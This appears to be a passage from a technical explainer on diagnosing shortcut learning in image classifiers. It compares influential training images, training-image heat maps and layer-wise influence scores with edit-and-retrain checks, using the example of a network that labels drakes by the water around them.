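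The researchers suspected that the training set had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. An atlas can't confirm this, because it shows what the network learned but not which photographs it learned that from. A list of influential images could help identify those photographs.

Such a list would probably help less with another fault described in the same article. One detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the label changed to "great white shark". Sharks and baseballs presumably don't appear together in the training photographs, so nobody would find this fault by looking for a background that the shark photographs share.

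### A list of ponds

Suppose a developer asks which training images support the network's label for a photo of a drake on a pond. The list will probably show other drakes on ponds, correctly labelled and similar to the test image, so nothing seems wrong. A network that recognised the bird itself could produce much the same list.

A shortcut can even make the list of influential training images look better. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to depend on an artificial cue, then measured what share of the most influential training images belonged to the same class as the test image. The share rose when the network used the shortcut. Hanawa's team used this class test to judge whether explanations look sensible, but Adebayo's team warn that it can give false confidence in a faulty network.

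Influence scores are better at finding wrong labels. In the TracIn experiment described earlier, the first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images.

Mislabelled images rank high because the network fits them badly. A correctly labelled drake on a pond is easy to fit, so it would rank low. The few drakes on grass might rank high even when correctly labelled, because they are hard to fit. A developer looking for wrong labels who kept finding these drakes would have a useful hint about the fault.

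### When nobody suspects the water

In the user study described earlier, Adebayo and colleagues found that influential training images didn't help people detect a shortcut, with or without a warning. Their wider experiments used hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, with a text tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images moved more than 85% of them to the cue's class, and as sound if each cue moved fewer than 10%. The noodles, at 45%, would fall between these limits, so the artificial faults were probably stronger than many real ones.

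The participants' median ratings, from 1 (would definitely not recommend the network) to 5 (definitely would), were:

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw influential images gave sound and faulty networks the same median rating. When given no warning, they rated both one point lower than people who saw only predictions. The images seem to have made them more cautious without helping them tell sound networks from faulty ones.

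Adebayo's team conclude that the list can confirm a suspicion if the user chooses a test image containing the suspected cue. In the running example, a developer who already suspects the water could take a goose on a pond that the network labels "drake" and check whether the top training images also show a pond, but a developer without that suspicion wouldn't know to do this.

The influence scores in this study came from a linear model trained to imitate each network, because influence functions can be inaccurate for deep networks. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's. Better scores might change the list, but the viewer still wouldn't know what to look for in it.

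Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information about a fault even if people can't see it. For each artificial cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple images of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation whether the network was faulty. With influential images chosen by TracIn, this classifier was right 68% to 89% of the time on networks it had not seen before, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better than chance even when the test image came from an unaffected class and had no cue.

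The result shows that a shortcut has a detectable effect on the list. The result is less helpful to someone with a single suspect network, because the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers already knew were faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all used the same cue.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, ran a comparable test for synthesised images. They implanted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 by altering its training data. A small sticker triggered some faults, and a visual style triggered others. An ordinary object triggered the most realistic ones, so a photograph containing a fork might get the label "cicada". Participants saw images synthesised for the affected class and chose the trigger from eight options. There were 1,000 participants, 100 for each of nine methods and 100 for all the methods combined.

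Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single method reached 50% on average. Images made with the Fourier method gave no convincing evidence of success, and no method worked for the faults based on style. Pictures of ten hidden units were less useful than pictures of the class logit, although the researchers had picked the units that raised the logit most when they doubled each unit's activation. They suggest that a network usually uses several units together to recognise a feature, and that some of the ten pictures showed things unrelated to the fault.

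Synthesis has one advantage here, because it doesn't need a photograph that contains the cue. But Casper and colleagues point out that networks learn implanted faults especially strongly, so real ones may be harder to find.

### Which part of which training image

An influential photograph of a drake on a pond doesn't show whether the bird or the pond mattered. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address this by making a heat map of the training image instead of the test image:

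1. For a test image $z_{\text{test}}$ and each training image $z$ with pixels $x$, compute the cosine between their loss gradients:
$$s=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\,\nabla_\theta L(z)\big).$$
2. Pick training images with high scores, which help the prediction, or with very negative ones, which harm it.
3. Differentiate the score with respect to the training image's pixels. The result, $\nabla_x s$, is the heat map.
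4. Repeat step 3 for about 50 copies of the training image with added noise and average the maps.

The motivating example for the method is a linear model that should learn the sum of its two inputs. The second input is zero in every training example except (0, 2), which has the label 2. If the penalty on the weights is 1, the model's second weight is 4/5, and it predicts 2.4 for the test input (0, 3). This prediction comes entirely from the second input of that one training example. In a deep network, however, the map shows where small changes would alter the score, which is not the same as dividing the prediction among the pixels.

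The maps depend on the test image. In a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when the test image showed a dog.

In the experiment closest to the drake example, a ResNet-18 learned to tell sheep from cows, and every training photograph of a sheep had a red square in the corner. The network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one of these mistakes, an ordinary heat map of the test image highlighted the sheep. It could not have shown the square, because the image had none. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and their heat maps highlighted the square. A heat map of a drake on a lawn likewise can't mark the missing water, but heat maps of the training photographs might mark the water in them.

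This seems to go further than Adebayo's team thought possible, since the test image lacked the cue. But Bacha and George had added the square themselves, so they knew what to look for. They didn't test whether other people would notice it, and a red square is much easier to recognise as a fault than a pond behind a duck.

They also tested the maps on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 pairs, each made up of a test image and a helpful image that the network had not trained on. For each pair, they kept some of the helpful image's pixels, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and took one training step on the result. The table gives the change in the test image's loss (lower is better).

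| Pixels kept | Chosen by the map | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 |
| 30% | −0.042 | +0.074 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

Pixels chosen by the map were clearly more useful up to 60%, but the difference at 70% was within the margin of error. Keeping 30% of the pixels helped less than keeping 10%, perhaps because the partly blanked images were so unnatural. The test also measures the effect of one extra training step, and in Li and colleagues' comparison such effects were almost unrelated to those of re-optimising the network. The maps may therefore be right about the next step but wrong about what the network learned from a photograph during training.

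### Influence layer by layer

Aamir, Tamosiunaite and Wörgötter (2023), in *Interpreting the decisions of CNNs via influence functions*, divide the influence score by layer instead of by pixel. They apply the influence formula to the weights $\theta_l$ of one layer at a time:

$$I_l(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_{\theta_l}L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H_l^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_l}L(z),$$

where $H_l$ is that layer's part of the Hessian. The total score is the sum over VGG16's 16 layers, which leaves out interactions between them.

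They computed scores for 30,000 training images from ten ImageNet classes and 200 test images. The test set had 50 original photographs and three altered versions of each: one with a white background, one in the style of a famous painting, and one with the texture of another class.

| Version | Labels | Layer-by-layer scores |
|---|---|---|
| White background | Nearly all correct | Similar to the originals in every layer |
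| Painting style | Some correct | Varied most in the middle layers |
| Another class's texture | All wrong | Highest in the last layers |

For these classes, the background mattered little. Removing it lowered the network's score for birds only from 0.95 to 0.92, although the score for bicycles fell from 0.50 to 0.34. Texture mattered far more, and the network classified a cat with an elephant's texture as an elephant. If a developer put drakes on a white background and the score fell sharply, that would suggest the classifier relies on the water.

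The edited photographs provide most of this evidence, and the influence scores are harder to interpret. Average scores ranged from about 0.00003 for cats to a billion for buses, both in the painting style, which suggests the calculation was unstable. The meaning of the sign is also unclear. By the formula, a positive score means extra weight on the training image raises the test loss, but Aamir and colleagues associate high scores with correct labels. They propose retraining the layers that show a bias, but a peak in one layer doesn't mean the fault arose there.

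### Confirming that the water is responsible

Once either tool suggests that the network relies on the water, the simplest check is to edit the photograph. A developer can put the same drake on grass, or remove the bird and leave the pond. If the network drops the label on grass or keeps it for the empty pond, it uses the water. Each edit also makes the photograph less natural, so it needs a control, such as the random patches in the noodle test or equally strong noise on the bird.

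Silencing a unit tests whether the network uses the water through that unit. In the last hidden layer, we can calculate the effect on the logits exactly, because each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Suppose the water unit has an activation of 3, with weights of 0.8 for "drake" and 0.1 for "goose". Setting the activation to zero lowers the two logits by 2.4 and 0.3, so the lead of "drake" over "goose" shrinks by 2.1. If the lead was 1.5, the label changes to "goose". If the label stays the same, the network may still depend on the water, since other units may respond to it.

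To find where the fault came from, which neither check shows, the developer has to change the training data and retrain the network. ImageNet has about 1,300 training photographs per class. If 1,100 of the drakes are on water, a network trained without those has only 200 drakes left and may do worse for that reason alone. A fair comparison is a network trained on 200 drakes chosen at random, most of them on water. If the network trained without the water photographs is consistently better at recognising drakes on lawns over several training runs, those photographs were responsible for the fault.

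Bacha and George ran a similar test with an artificial cue, training a small network on CIFAR-10's dogs, ships and automobiles. They added a coloured patch to a proportion of the dogs and retrained the network for each of 17 proportions, from 0% to 100%. As the proportion rose, the network increasingly labelled ships with the patch as dogs, and more of the strongest pixels in the heat maps of the most harmful training images fell on the patch. The network could still recognise dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had it. If the same holds for ducks, a modest number of training images of drakes on grass may be enough for the network to recognise a drake on a lawn, but it could still label other birds on ponds as drakes.

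Sometimes data preparation introduces the cue. *PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that starts from influential training examples and traces them back through the recorded processing steps. If a script had cropped the drake photographs so tightly that they showed little but water around the bird, the developer could correct the script and retrain on the same photographs.
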